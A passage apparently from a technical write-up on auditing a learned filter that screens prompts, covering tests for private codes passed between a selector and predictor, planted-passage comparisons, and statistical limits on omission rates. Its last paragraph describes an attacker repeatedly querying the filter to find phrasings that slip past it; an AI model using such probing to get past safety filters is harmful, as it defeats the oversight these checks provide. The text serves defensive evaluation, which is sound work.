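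High overlap between runs can also be misleading, because every run may learn the same shortcut from the data, or the same code if one code clearly gives the lowest training loss.

A more informative test would pair the selector from one run with the predictor from another. The new predictor should still perform well if the selector passes on real evidence, but not if it passes on an arbitrary code. Some drop in performance is normal even with real evidence, because the new predictor trained on slightly different masks. This test follows from how private codes work, but none of the experiments described here used it.

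Comparing runs is more useful with planted passages. If two runs each drop 80 of the same 1,000 passages, and their omissions are unrelated, about six should be missing from both. If 60 are missing from both, the runs share a blind spot that averaging them or choosing a better seed would not fix. The auditor can then look for what those 60 passages have in common.

### What a perfect test result leaves open

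Suppose the selector keeps every planted passage in 300 independent trials. If its true omission rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no omissions would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The selector could therefore still drop up to about 1 per cent of such passages. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without an omission.

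The limit is looser for any single type of passage. If the auditor divides the 300 trials equally among three positions and two levels of explicitness, each combination gets 50 trials. Even with no omissions in those 50, the true omission rate could be nearly 6 per cent. An auditor worried about implied threats at the end of long prompts should therefore run several hundred trials of that kind.

The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the planted ones. An attacker who can query the filter repeatedly can instead search for phrasings that get past the selector. If 1 per cent of phrasings do, an attacker who tries 300 independent ones has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.
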